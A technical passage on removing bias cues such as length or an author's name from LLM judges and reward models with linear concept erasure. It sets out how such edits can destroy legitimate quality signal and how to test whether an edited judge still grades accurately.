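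The same post warns that this edit can add nonlinear information about the concept, because the shift depends on the label. For example, if the activations in both groups are whole numbers and the group means differ by 0.5, the edited values all end in .25 in one group and .75 in the other, so a nonlinear predictor could tell the groups apart perfectly. In preliminary experiments, neural networks trained from scratch on the edited data often predicted the concept better than networks trained on the original data. EleutherAI therefore recommends the edit mainly for frozen models, which can't learn to use the added information. Another EleutherAI post derives the smallest edit that needs no labels at the time of use. This edit replaces z with its expected value given the activation, which is hard to estimate in high dimensions.

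### What linear guardedness leaves open

Nonlinear predictors can often still detect the cue. After 35 rounds of INLP on word vectors, a linear classifier's accuracy at predicting gender had fallen from 100% to 49.3%, but a neural network with one hidden layer still reached 85%. On vectors edited with R-LACE, nonlinear classifiers exceeded 90%. The linear head of a reward model can't use this information, but the upper layers of a generative judge might, because they are nonlinear.

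A linear score can still separate the groups in some cases. Suppose nine of ten answers with the cue score 1 and the tenth scores −9, while all ten answers without it score 0. Both groups average zero, so the condition holds, yet a cut-off at 0.5 classifies 19 of the 20 correctly. The guarantee covers average convex loss, not the number of correct classifications. Haghighatkhah and colleagues acknowledge that mean projection is similarly sensitive to outliers.

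The guarantee also applies only to the data used to fit the edit. He et al. show that on new data, the squared difference left between the group means grows with the ratio of dimensions to fitting examples. If the activations have several thousand dimensions, an edit fitted on a few hundred answers may therefore leave much of the cue in place.

Guardedness also need not hold within subgroups. Ravfogel and colleagues point out that gender can be hidden across a set of biographies but still be detectable among those of nurses. After He and colleagues edited hospital X-rays with LEACE, a classifier could still detect a chest tube among patients with the same diagnosis. Similarly, a judge could have no length bias on average but score long answers higher in mathematics and short ones higher in conversation.

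Finally, the theorem does not guarantee that the judge will still perform well on its own task. LEACE minimises the average distance that activations move, but *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) points out that it does not account for what the readout uses. Even a small edit can therefore delete the component the score depends on.

### Editing one layer or all of them

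Editing a reward model's final activation directly changes the input to the head. In a generative judge, many layers follow an edit at a middle layer, and they may rebuild the cue from nonlinear traces of it. Editing every layer prevents this but disturbs the model more.

Belrose and colleagues tried both LEACE and INLP on parts of speech, such as noun and verb, erasing the 18 categories from one layer of BERT at a time. LEACE removed 17 dimensions. It barely affected BERT's ability to fill in missing words until layer 8, and hurt it most at layer 11. INLP removed 360 dimensions and did the most harm at layer 6, so the choice of method changed which layer seemed to matter most.

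To edit every layer, Belrose et al. worked upward from the first. At each layer, they fitted LEACE to the activations, applied it, and passed the edited activations to the next layer. Fitting every layer on the unedited model would be simpler, but each edit changes the activations in later layers, so the later edits would no longer match their inputs and might miss part of the concept. Karvonen and Marks also edit every layer, at every token position.

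Repeated edits can be unstable. LEACE is not an orthogonal projection, so it can lengthen activations, and at certain layers of some models they grew without limit. The researchers fixed this by mixing LEACE's matrix with SAL's, which never lengthens an activation, in the proportion that keeps the total variance from growing. The mixture still erases the concept because both matrices send the same directions to zero.

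The main experiment applied this procedure to seven language models of the time. The table shows their error at predicting text, in bits per byte (a byte is about one English letter). The random edit deleted a random subspace with as many dimensions as the part-of-speech subspace. The last column shows the error from predicting each token using only how common it is.

| Model | No edit | Random subspace | LEACE | SAL | Token frequency only |
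|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 3.26 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

Deleting a random subspace barely raised the models' error, while erasing part of speech with LEACE multiplied it by 2.5 to 5.6. SAL raised the error more in every model and always left the model worse than guessing from token frequency. Since both methods remove the same linear information, Belrose and colleagues attribute SAL's larger effect to damage to other information, and note that using SAL alone would have exaggerated how much the models rely on part of speech.

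Some of the performance drop from LEACE may still be collateral damage. The random subspace had the same number of dimensions, but erasing it probably disturbed the activations less, because they are likely to vary much more along part-of-speech directions than along random ones. Part of speech is also far more important for predicting text than a cue like an author's name, so erasing a typical bias direction from a judge should reduce its performance much less than these figures suggest.

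## Why removal can take legitimate signal with it

An edit meant to remove a cue such as length or an author's name can also delete information about quality, even when the readout is a single linear layer.

### What a projection does to a frozen score

Deleting the unit vector v from every activation has the same effect on a linear head's output as changing the head's weights from w to w − (w · v)v. If v has a component along quality, the weight on quality changes too.

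Suppose an activation has two coordinates, quality and length, and a head has weights w = (1, 0.5), so two units of length count as much as one unit of quality. The clean length direction is (0, 1), and a contaminated estimate of it might be (0.6, 0.8). The table shows how deleting each direction affects a better, longer answer at (2, 3) and a worse, shorter one at (1.5, 1).

| Deleted direction | Weights afterwards | Score of (2, 3) | Score of (1.5, 1) |
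|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0.5) | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | (0.4, −0.3) | −0.1 | 0.3 |

Deleting the contaminated direction costs the judge 60% of its weight on quality and makes it penalise length, so the better answer loses.

The direction (0.6, 0.8) is the mean difference (0.75, 1) scaled to a unit vector. An editor would find it if answers in the sample were 0.75 better for each extra unit of length. With weights (0.4, −0.3), a longer answer wins only if it is better by more than 0.75 per extra unit of length, so the judge in effect grades each answer against the average for its length. The answer at (2, 3) is two units longer than its rival, so it would need to be more than 1.5 better to win, but it is only 0.5 better.

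The same deletion does more harm to a more biased judge. If the head's weight on length were 2 instead of 0.5, the new weights would be (−0.32, 0.24), and the judge would prefer the worse of two equally long answers. An unbiased judge with weights (1, 0) would end up with (0.64, −0.48), a bias against length. Kumar and colleagues illustrate this case with a classifier that predicts profession and ignores gender. After a projection along a slanted gender direction, its predictions depend on gender.

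Deleting a length direction can also remove information about quality, for three reasons. First, long answers in the sample may happen to be better, which skews the estimate of the direction. Matched pairs can correct this. Second, the model may represent length and quality along overlapping directions, so even a perfect estimate of the length direction contains some information about quality. Third, long answers may really be better in general, in which case careful sampling won't remove the correlation.

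### Overlapping directions

Let g and v be unit vectors for quality and length, and let ρ be the cosine between them. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) point out in *Hidden, Not Deleted* that deleting v turns g into g − ρv, which has a squared length of 1 − ρ². This leaves 64% of the squared length at ρ = 0.6, but less than 10% at ρ = 0.95.

If the head reads quality along g, the score gap between a good and a poor answer shrinks by the same factor. The ranking would stay the same if only quality and length affected the score, but features perpendicular to v, and any noise in them, keep their full effect. At ρ = 0.95, a quality difference would have to be about ten times as large as before to outweigh them.

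A linear edit can avoid the shrinkage by sending v to zero and leaving g unchanged. Samanta and colleagues prove that such an edit must stretch some vector by at least 1/√(1 − ρ²), which is 1.25 at ρ = 0.6 and 3.2 at ρ = 0.95. This is because the part of g perpendicular to v has length √(1 − ρ²), and the edit has to rebuild all of g from it. Any noise in that part grows by the same factor. If v and g point in the same or opposite directions, no linear edit can delete one and keep the other.

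Samanta and colleagues tested the case where two features, A and B, point in exactly opposite directions. They used 30 small autoencoders, which are networks that compress their input and then reconstruct it. Each network compressed 16 features, each present about a tenth of the time, into four numbers. The researchers then tried to remove B. The table gives the AUC for detecting B from the model's output, and the mean squared error in reconstructing A and in reconstructing the 15 features other than B.

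| Intervention | AUC for B | Error on A | Error on all 15 others |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.853 | 0.0203 | 0.0228 |
| Delete B's direction | 0.499 | 0.0457 | 0.0276 |
| LEACE | 0.502 | 0.0440 | 0.0270 |
| Shrink B's output to 1/17 | 0.853 | 0.0203 | 0.0228 |
| Train B's output to stay small | 0.504 | 0.0203 | 0.0228 |

Both edits to the activations more than doubled the error on A. The edited models did worse on A than a model that reported it as absent for every input, which would have an error of about 0.041. This doesn't contradict LEACE's guarantee, which doesn't cover A.

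Training B's output to stay small left A unaffected, but this requires B to have its own output, whereas a judge's score combines quality and length in one number. The suppressed models also still contained B, and restoring a single parameter brought the AUC back to 0.820.

Exact opposites are an extreme case, and Samanta and colleagues do not claim that large language models behave like their autoencoder. But they found that such geometry can arise without anyone imposing it. When A and B occurred independently, 13 of 240 trained models placed them in nearly opposite directions (a cosine below −0.9), compared with 116 of 240 when A and B never occurred together. Each feature was also rarer in the second condition, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of co-occurrence. For real judges, the overlap between a cue and quality has to be measured case by case.

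### When the cue and quality go together in the world

If long answers really are better on average, keeping length from affecting the score is a different goal from making length unreadable. In the two-coordinate example, deleting (0, 1) keeps length from affecting the score, but a linear classifier could still guess an answer's length from its quality. To achieve linear guardedness when the quality gap is real, the editor would have to delete the mean difference, which points along (0.6, 0.8), the direction that looked like a bad estimate earlier.

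He and colleagues prove a general version of this conflict. Suppose that 80% of long answers are good but only 20% of short ones are, and that within each group good answers score d points higher on average than poor ones. Guardedness makes the two groups' average scores equal. Because the shares of good answers differ by 0.6, a long answer must then score 0.6d less on average than a short answer of the same quality. A good long answer therefore beats a poor short one by only 0.4d on average, while a good short answer beats a poor long one by 1.6d.

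In an experiment on chest X-rays, the task was to detect a collapsed lung and the cue was a chest tube, which doctors use to treat the condition. About 88% of images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of images without one. Erasing the cue with LEACE lowered a linear classifier's AUC for collapsed lungs from 0.907 to 0.731, and collapsed lungs with a tube became harder to detect than those without. A small neural network's AUC fell by only 0.021, so most of the information remained in nonlinear form.

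The loss was much smaller for weaker correlations. Across 85 pairs of facial attributes in photos, linear classifiers lost 0.011 to 0.014 in AUC, depending on the image model, when comparing people who differed in the erased attribute. In the most strongly correlated third of the pairs, they lost 0.031 to 0.039. He and colleagues could predict these losses quite accurately from statistics computed before the edit, so a developer could estimate them in advance. But they trained their classifiers on the edited data, and a judge with a frozen readout could lose more.

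Nonlinear edits face a limit too. In 2023, *Robust Concept Erasure via Kernelized Rate-Distortion Maximization* (2023) described the minimum loss needed to erase a concept completely as an open question. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives a bound. Let X be the original activation, A the cue and Z the edited activation. Erasure is perfect if Z contains no information about A, even for nonlinear predictors. In that case,

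I(Z; X) ≤ H(X|A)

The left side is the information, in bits, that Z retains about X. The right side is the uncertainty about X that remains once A is known. The bound holds because the edit computes Z from X alone, so I(Z; X) = I(Z; A) + I(Z; X|A). Perfect erasure makes the first term zero, and the second can't exceed H(X|A). The paper assumes a finite set of possible activations, each of which occurs with only one value of the cue.

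A yes-or-no cue contains at most one bit, so the bound may require only a small loss of total information, but an edit that meets it can still remove all the information about quality, which a judge needs. Suppose 40 of 50 long answers and 10 of 50 short answers are good, and the activations record only length and quality. An edit could replace each activation with a note of whether the answer is typical for its length, meaning good if long and poor if short. Each group has 40 typical answers, so the note hides length perfectly, and it retains 0.72 bits, the most the bound allows. But half of the typical answers are good, and so are half of the atypical ones, so the note gives a judge no information about quality.

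The best edit would instead leave this judge with each answer's rank within its own length group. The top fifth of each group would be good and the bottom fifth poor. The middle three fifths would contain 30 good long answers and 30 poor short ones that the judge couldn't tell apart. It would classify 70 of the 100 answers correctly, compared with 100 before the edit and 80 for a judge that went by length alone.

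### When a cue is legitimate

Whether such a loss counts as damage depends on how the cue relates to quality. *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) notes that people often discuss spurious correlations without defining them. People usually think of them as useful in the training data but unreliable in general, while causality researchers treat them as correlations with no direct causal explanation. These definitions can classify the same cue differently, and for judges it helps to distinguish three cases.

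Some cues are irrelevant once quality is known. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) calls a feature spurious if the expected true reward doesn't depend on it when the prompt and the answer's other features are held fixed. A "GPT-2:" label on an answer should be spurious in this sense, and a judge can ignore it without judging any worse.

A cue can also be a proxy for quality that the judge can't observe. A judge that can't follow a proof might reasonably give some weight to whether the author is a mathematician, but a judge that could check each step would have no use for that information. Whether a cue is legitimate or a bias can therefore depend on how capable the judge is.

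Finally, a cue can be part of the quality being judged. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) formalizes this with the probability of necessity, the chance that changing a feature would change the correct label. Replacing the director's name in a film review doesn't change its sentiment, so the name has a low probability of necessity. The word "not" has a high one because removing it often changes what a sentence implies, even though its presence alone doesn't determine the label.

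Joshi and colleagues compared the two kinds of feature in a model that decides whether one sentence follows from another. The irrelevant feature was a "!!" at the end of a sentence. The other was the number of words the sentences shared, which matters to the answer but does not decide it. They balanced the training data so that neither feature predicted the label, applied INLP, and retrained the linear readout. Removing "!!" barely affected accuracy, but removing word overlap caused a large drop on the hardest group, pairs that share most of their words although one sentence does not follow from the other. Removing overlap took about 300 rounds of INLP, so part of the drop may come from deleting so many directions. Still, the result shows that a feature can matter to a judgment without being correlated with the right answer.

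### Length, hedging and gender

Length can be any of the three. If a question asks for three causes of a war and an answer gives only one, the answer is shorter because it is incomplete. A judge that can identify the causes doesn't need to rely on length, but one without the relevant historical information might use length as a proxy. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), human raters may also prefer long answers when the content is hard to evaluate, because length suggests thoroughness. If the question asks for 500 words, length is part of the answer's quality.

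Most of the effect of length on reward models' scores appears to be unwarranted. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024) subtracted an estimate of length's contribution from the scores of 33 reward models, and their performance on the RewardBench benchmark rose by 3.11 points on average. But accuracy can rise on average while falling on some kinds of comparison. The method in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) raised accuracy on pairs where people preferred the shorter answer and lowered it where they preferred the longer one. The drop is hard to interpret because a model that always picked the longer answer would get every such pair right, so the method may have removed that shortcut, a legitimate signal, or both.

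Fein and colleagues deleted a length direction from five reward models and tested them on mathematics problems. Before the deletion, an older model, DeBERTa, chose the correct answer 83.7% of the time when that answer was verbose and 49.5% when it was concise. After the deletion, its accuracy was near chance in both cases, at 46.6% and 45.8%, so the direction apparently carried most of what the model used to tell the answers apart. The four newer models gained 2 to 19 percentage points on verbose correct answers and changed by less than a point on concise ones.

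Hedging is harder to classify. A judge that can't check facts may treat "probably" as a sign that the author doesn't know, which makes hedging a proxy for error. But an answer is better when it is calibrated, meaning its stated confidence matches how likely it is to be right. A hedge therefore improves a wrong answer and weakens a right one. If right and wrong answers are equally common, these effects can cancel, leaving hedging uncorrelated with quality. A developer might then conclude that confidence is irrelevant and erase its direction, and the judge could no longer reward well-placed hedges. A linear head can't reward them anyway, because it can't make the value of a hedge depend on whether the answer is correct, but the upper layers of a generative judge can.

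Hedged answers also tend to be longer, because qualifications take up words. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small language model against a reward model and subtracted a length penalty from the score. At the strongest penalty, average answers shrank from 204 tokens to 170, while average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. The AUC for predicting correctness from stated confidence fell from 0.72 to 0.65, and accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Without the penalty, these measures stayed where they had been before training. The result suggests that suppressing length can also suppress legitimate hedging, although the experiment penalized the score rather than erasing a direction.

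A judge may need to use gender when grading one part of a sentence and ignore it when grading another. Suppose it grades French translations of "The nurse put the cup on the table". It should mark down "le table", because "table" is feminine in French, but not a translation that makes the nurse a man, because the English doesn't specify the nurse's gender. Whether an editor can remove the stereotype about nurses and keep grammatical gender depends on how much their directions overlap in the model, and on the labels used to estimate them. A direction estimated from masculine and feminine words in general will probably mix the two.

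### Removing a predictive cue for the sake of fairness

Some people would remove certain cues even if they improved accuracy. *LEACE* notes that popular notions of fairness require that protected attributes, such as gender, not causally affect predictions. Suppose a model screens job applications, and applicants from one group are better qualified on average because they went to better schools. A name that reveals the group then helps predict skills the application doesn't show. But a model that uses the name would mark down well-qualified applicants from the other group because of their group's average. People who think this is unfair would accept some loss of accuracy to avoid it. Some of the measured loss may not be real if the reference labels come from biased past hiring decisions.

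One objection is that erasure is a poor way to make a model's decisions fair. Kumar and colleagues showed that a projection can make a fair classifier unfair, and they suggest imposing fairness conditions on a model's predictions instead of its activations. They argue that this task is better defined, easier to interpret and more relevant when the aim is fair decisions. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* also acknowledges that fair outcomes don't always require complete erasure.

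Complete erasure can also conflict with the principle that motivates it. The result of He and colleagues implies that if the groups differ in how many applicants are qualified, linear guardedness requires a useful linear score to treat equally qualified applicants from different groups differently. If the score separates qualified from unqualified applicants equally well in both groups, applicants from the group with more qualified members must score lower than equally qualified applicants from the other group. Some people would defend this as a correction for unequal schooling, but that aim differs from making the score ignore group membership. To stop a name from making a difference, the edit only needs to remove the name's own effect on the score, which a developer can measure by swapping names on otherwise identical applications.

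## How to test whether a debiased judge still grades accurately

A judge that gave every application the same score would pass the name-swapping test, so the developer must also check that the edited judge still prefers the better applicant. A full test has six steps:

1. Collect test items with reference labels that don't come from the judge.
2. Sort the items by whether the cue is present and whether it points to the better answer.
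3. Record the judge's decision on every item before and after the edit.
4. Make the same edit along random directions.
5. Try several edit strengths.
6. Repeat the comparison on subjects that played no part in finding the direction or choosing the strength.

### Reference labels

If the labels came from the judge or a closely related model, the unedited judge will match them partly for that reason, and any edit that changes its verdicts will look harmful. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026), a benchmark for reward models that grade research reports, takes its labels from scores by Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3-mini. To limit this circularity, the researchers tested 19 other models and had people verify the labels.

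Labels can also come from how the items are built. For *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) built 96 sets of three short programs: a correct one, an equivalent one written differently, and a faulty one. They checked every program on every permitted input, so they knew which comparisons should end in a tie and which had a correct winner.

Most judging tasks need human labels, which can carry the same bias as the judge. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) warns that fluency, formatting and a confident tone can influence expert raters too. If raters favour long answers, removing a judge's length bias will make it seem less accurate.

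Random labelling errors have the opposite effect and hide damage. Suppose a judge picks the better of two answers with true accuracy a, and a share e of the labels is wrong for reasons unrelated to the judge's mistakes. A special case of a formula in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives the measured accuracy:

a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

If a fraction e of the labels are wrong, the measured change in accuracy is the true change multiplied by 1 − 2e. With 10% of the labels wrong, a true drop of 5 points is measured as a drop of 4.

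Public benchmarks contain labeling errors. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, collected answers from 114 models on seven benchmarks, four of which test judges, and looked for labels that stronger models reject more often than weaker models do. Of the 200 most suspicious labels, 95% were wrong according to a consensus of strong models. One reward model, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, agreed with the wrong labels 78% of the time, compared with 38% for other reward models. It may have been trained on related data or tuned too closely to the benchmarks. An edit that made it agree with fewer of these wrong labels would lower its benchmark accuracy without making it a worse judge.

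Some items have no single right answer, so Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, suggest letting raters mark every option they find reasonable. When they compared five commercial models as judges of toxicity, the usual validation method selected a judge that performed 34% worse than the one their method selected. In a test of debiasing, pairs where either answer is defensible can reveal the judge's leaning, but they shouldn't count towards its accuracy. Disagreement between raters also limits how closely a judge can agree with them. On one labelling task in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), a model judge's agreement with an expert, corrected for chance, was 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect, while two experts' agreement with each other was 0.54.

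Human labels are expensive, so a developer may have a model label everything and people relabel a random sample. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) describes a method whose estimates stay valid even if the model's labels are biased, because validity depends on the random choice of items to check. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) describes a method that combines several imperfect raters and needs no trusted labels, but it assumes that the raters' errors are independent given the true label. Long texts can make raters err together, so a test of length bias would have to include length in the statistical model.

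### Comparing verdicts before and after

Items are cue-neutral when neither answer has the cue or both have it equally. Bias can't explain a wrong verdict on these items, so a fall in accuracy means the edit has damaged the judge's grading. A successful edit should raise accuracy on items where the worse answer has the cue. Accuracy may fall on items where the better answer has it, because the biased judge sometimes chose that answer for the cue rather than its quality. But if the groups are equally difficult, accuracy on those items shouldn't fall below accuracy on neutral items. If it does, the judge has begun to penalise the cue.

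Five measures cover most of what a developer needs to know:

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on cue-neutral items | Share of neutral items where the verdict matches the label |
| Biased verdicts corrected | Of the items where the unedited judge wrongly chose the answer with the cue, the share it gets right after the edit |
| Correct verdicts kept | Of the items the unedited judge got right, the share it still gets right |
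| Rank correlation | How well the order of the judge's scores matches the order of the reference ratings, from −1 to 1 |
| Calibration | How well confidence matches accuracy, so that verdicts given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time |

*Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) explains that the usual measure is accuracy for judges tested on pairs and correlation for judges that rate single answers.

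The share of biased verdicts corrected and the share of correct verdicts kept must be interpreted together, because a judge that decides by coin toss corrects half of the biased verdicts but keeps only half of the correct ones. The number of flipped verdicts, which some experiments on self-preference report, is therefore not very informative by itself. If the judge's output varies from run to run, the developer should also run the unedited judge twice to see how many verdicts change by chance.

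Calibration has a similar weakness, because a judge that flips a coin and always reports 50% confidence is perfectly calibrated but useless. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, points out that the standard measure of calibration error mixes a model's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones with its general tendency towards confidence or caution.

### Separating discrimination from threshold

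Signal detection theory, from the study of human perception, separates these two traits. Suppose a judge compares its own answer with a rival's. It makes a noisy estimate of how much better its own answer is, and chooses that answer if the estimate exceeds a threshold. The estimates form two overlapping bell curves, one for pairs where its own answer is better and one for pairs where it is worse. Discrimination, d′, is the distance between the centres of the curves in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the centres.

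Let H be the share of pairs where the judge picks its own answer when it is better, and F the share where it does so when its own is worse. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, give the formulas, which assume that both curves have the same spread:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.9) = 1.28. A negative c means the judge leans towards its own answer.

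Suppose the judge's own answer is better in half the pairs and worse in the other half. The unedited judge picks its own answer in 90% of the pairs where that answer is better and 60% of the pairs where it is worse, so d′ = 1.28 − 0.25 = 1.03. The table compares two edits.

| Judge | Picks own when better | Picks own when worse | Picks own overall | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
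| Unedited | 90% | 60% | 75% | 65% | 1.03 | −0.77 |
| Edit A | 70% | 31% | 50.5% | 69.5% | 1.02 | −0.01 |
| Edit B | 60% | 45% | 52.5% | 57.5% | 0.38 | −0.06 |

Both edits bring the overall rate close to 50%, so a test that measured only self-preference would pass both. Edit A moves the threshold and leaves discrimination almost unchanged. Its accuracy is about 69.6%, the highest possible with a d′ of 1.03. Edit B removes most of the judge's discrimination and leaves it less accurate than it was with the bias.

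Edit A still loses correct verdicts. In pairs where the judge's own answer was the better one, the judge picked it 90 times out of 100 before the edit and 70 times out of 100 after, so it keeps at most 78% of those correct verdicts. Any shift of the threshold away from the judge's own answer loses some correct verdicts, so a developer who insisted on keeping all of them would reject a good edit.

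When a judge outputs a score for each answer, the AUC of the score difference measures discrimination without assuming the scores follow bell curves. The sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, should stay the same before and after the edit. Across 168,000 trials with three models, Cacioli found that raising the temperature shifted the criterion and increased the AUC.

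Many judges can also declare a tie, which makes their accuracy harder to assess. Usami and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-32B 102 pairs of answers under a neutral and a stricter prompt, with 204 verdicts for each prompt. Under the strict prompt, wrong choices fell from 35 to 16, but correct ones fell from 168 to 120 and ties rose from 1 to 67. The researchers note that these counts can't settle whether the judge became worse at finding the better answer or only more reluctant to name a winner. When they showed the judge two identical copies of an answer, it always declared a tie under both prompts, so that check alone would not have revealed the drop in correct choices.

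### Correcting the total instead of the judge

If the developer only needs to know how often one system beats another, a statistical correction can remove the effect of a threshold without any edit. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, estimate the true rate θ from the reported rate p:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

In our example, q₁ is the chance that the judge picks its own answer when its own answer is right, and q₀ is the chance that it picks the rival's answer when the rival's is right. For the unedited judge, θ = (0.75 + 0.40 − 1) / (0.40 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.5, the true rate. The individual verdicts remain biased, so this correction doesn't help when each verdict matters, as in hiring.

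People have to label some items to estimate q₀ and q₁. If the judge discriminates poorly, the correction is imprecise because its denominator is small. With 100 labelled items of each kind and a very large test set, the 95% interval is about ±19 points for the unedited judge, ±16 after edit A and ±46 after edit B. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) had a similarly wide interval, from −14.6 to +19.7 points, for the difference between two conditions with 48 labelled items each. Any edit changes q₀ and q₁, so the developer must estimate them again after each one.

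### Random directions, strengths and new subjects

Dong and colleagues used most of these checks on models deciding whether to call a tool, a task with the same two kinds of error. They steered five models towards calling a tool, and in three of them the chosen direction shifted the criterion at least three times as far as random directions of the same length did. In a set of sixteen models, the criterion shifted significantly in eleven, but only four of those also passed both of the study's control tests. These required the effect to be larger than that of random directions and to mostly remain after the directions for refusal, sycophancy and engagement were removed.

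A random direction of the same length may be too weak a control, because a model can be less sensitive to it. In a follow-up that trained models to imitate their steered versions, the researchers also strengthened the random direction until it disturbed the answers as much as the chosen one. At that strength, the random direction either did not shift the criterion or made the model give the same answer to everything. In an ablation test, the random edit should move activations as far, on average, as the bias edit does. If the random edit lowers d′ as much as the bias edit, the loss probably comes from the disturbance rather than from the information removed.

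Dong and colleagues chose the strength that shifted the criterion furthest while keeping d′ within 25% of its original value. This limit would be too loose for a judge. In the worked example, a 25% loss of d′ would lower the best possible accuracy from 69.6% to 65%, which would cancel the whole gain from removing the bias. Accuracy would look unchanged, so the developer should also set a limit on the loss of d′.

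A strength that works on one sample may also fail on another. For phi-4, one of the five models, the shift did not hold up when the researchers chose the strength on half of the examples and measured the shift on the rest. Because models lean differently on different tasks, the same push towards acting lowered accuracy in 12 of 25 combinations of model and benchmark. When the researchers instead chose the sign and strength from 50 labelled examples of each benchmark, accuracy fell in only one combination. Adding a constant to the score of one answer word did as well in 19 of 20 cases. Before editing any activations, a developer could try the same with a judge by subtracting a fixed amount from the score of its own answer.

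### Showing that an edit did no harm

A drop in accuracy that is not statistically significant does not show that an edit is safe. As *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) explains, a test with too few items to detect a real drop would be expected to give the same result. A non-inferiority test instead requires evidence that the edit does not reduce accuracy by too much. The developer chooses a margin in advance, the largest drop that would not matter, and computes a 95% interval for the change in accuracy. The edit passes only if the interval includes no drop equal to or larger than the margin.

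The verdict depends on both the margin and the number of items. Here is the same two-point drop measured on 400 and on 4,000 items:

| | 400 items | 4,000 items |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts that became wrong | 30 | 300 |
| Wrong verdicts that became correct | 22 | 220 |
| Change in accuracy | −2.0 points | −2.0 points |
| 95% interval | −5.5 to +1.5 | −3.1 to −0.9 |
| Significant drop? | No | Yes |
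| Passes with a 2-point margin? | No | No |
| Passes with a 5-point margin? | No | Yes |
| Passes with a 10-point margin? | Yes | Yes |

The smaller test finds no significant drop in accuracy, but it can't rule out a loss of more than five points, the margin used in some work on reward models. The larger test finds a significant drop, but one small enough to pass under that margin. Significance here is judged with McNemar's test, which compares how many items changed from right to wrong with how many changed from wrong to right.

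Researchers choose very different margins. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) set a margin of two points before its main comparison. *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles in English and Korean, allowed ten, so it counted models as equally good in both languages even when their scores differed significantly, by up to 4.8 points. *PRISM* (2026), a study of activation edits, added a seven-point margin after the results were in and therefore labels that analysis exploratory. *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins* (2026) develops tests that remain valid when the margin is chosen after seeing the data. Another option is to report the tightest margin that the data support, as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does. For the results in the table, those margins would be about 5.5 and 3.1 points.

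The same logic applies to discrimination. Dong and colleagues found no significant change in sensitivity in the four models they trained to imitate steered versions of themselves. But their equivalence test could bound the change in only two of them, to within ±0.12. Those two started with sensitivities of 0.75 and 0.36, so the second could have lost up to a third of its sensitivity. Their evidence from other benchmarks is stronger, since every change in AUC was equivalent to zero within ±0.02.

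Intervals are also too narrow if the test treats several verdicts on the same question as independent. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) recommends grouping verdicts by question and reporting false acceptances and false rejections separately.

Average accuracy can stay acceptable while accuracy on one group of items falls sharply. If accuracy rises by one point on 90% of items and falls by 15 on the rest, the average drops by only 0.6 points. In a larger study of 485 pairs, Usami and colleagues found that a judge with a strict prompt chose the better answer 80% of the time, enough to pass their threshold. On the 77 pairs that tested whether an answer follows precise instructions, it chose the better answer in only 58 of 154 verdicts (38%), compared with 59% under the neutral prompt. If an edit flipped 13% of verdicts, as in the table above, the interval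 for the change in accuracy on 77 items would be about ±8 points, even if accuracy stayed the same. A developer who cares about a subgroup therefore has to choose it in advance and collect enough items for it.

### JudgeBiasBench

JudgeBiasBench (March 2026), from Zhou and colleagues, tests twelve biases. It starts with 500 pairs of answers per bias, each labeled with a human preference. For seven biases, including length, citations and confident tone, a model rewrote both answers to weaken the cue in the better one and add it to the worse one. For gender and race, the researchers added a statement of identity to the better answer. The other three biases involved the order of the answers, a claim that most people prefer the worse one, and a phrase suggesting that the second answer corrects the first. Gemini 2.5 Pro rechecked the rewritten and identity pairs and removed those where the edits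 had changed which answer was better, which left 4,504 pairs in total. Two doctoral students checked 100 of the rewritten pairs and found that the original preference still held in 97.

The benchmark's main measure is the bias sensitivity rate (BSR), the share of originally correct verdicts that become wrong when the cue is added. Among 18 judges, BSR ranged from 10.2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 42.4% for Prometheus-7B, a model trained specifically to judge. Accuracy did not predict BSR well. Two reward models each scored 83% on the original pairs, but their BSRs were 11.4% and 23.3%.

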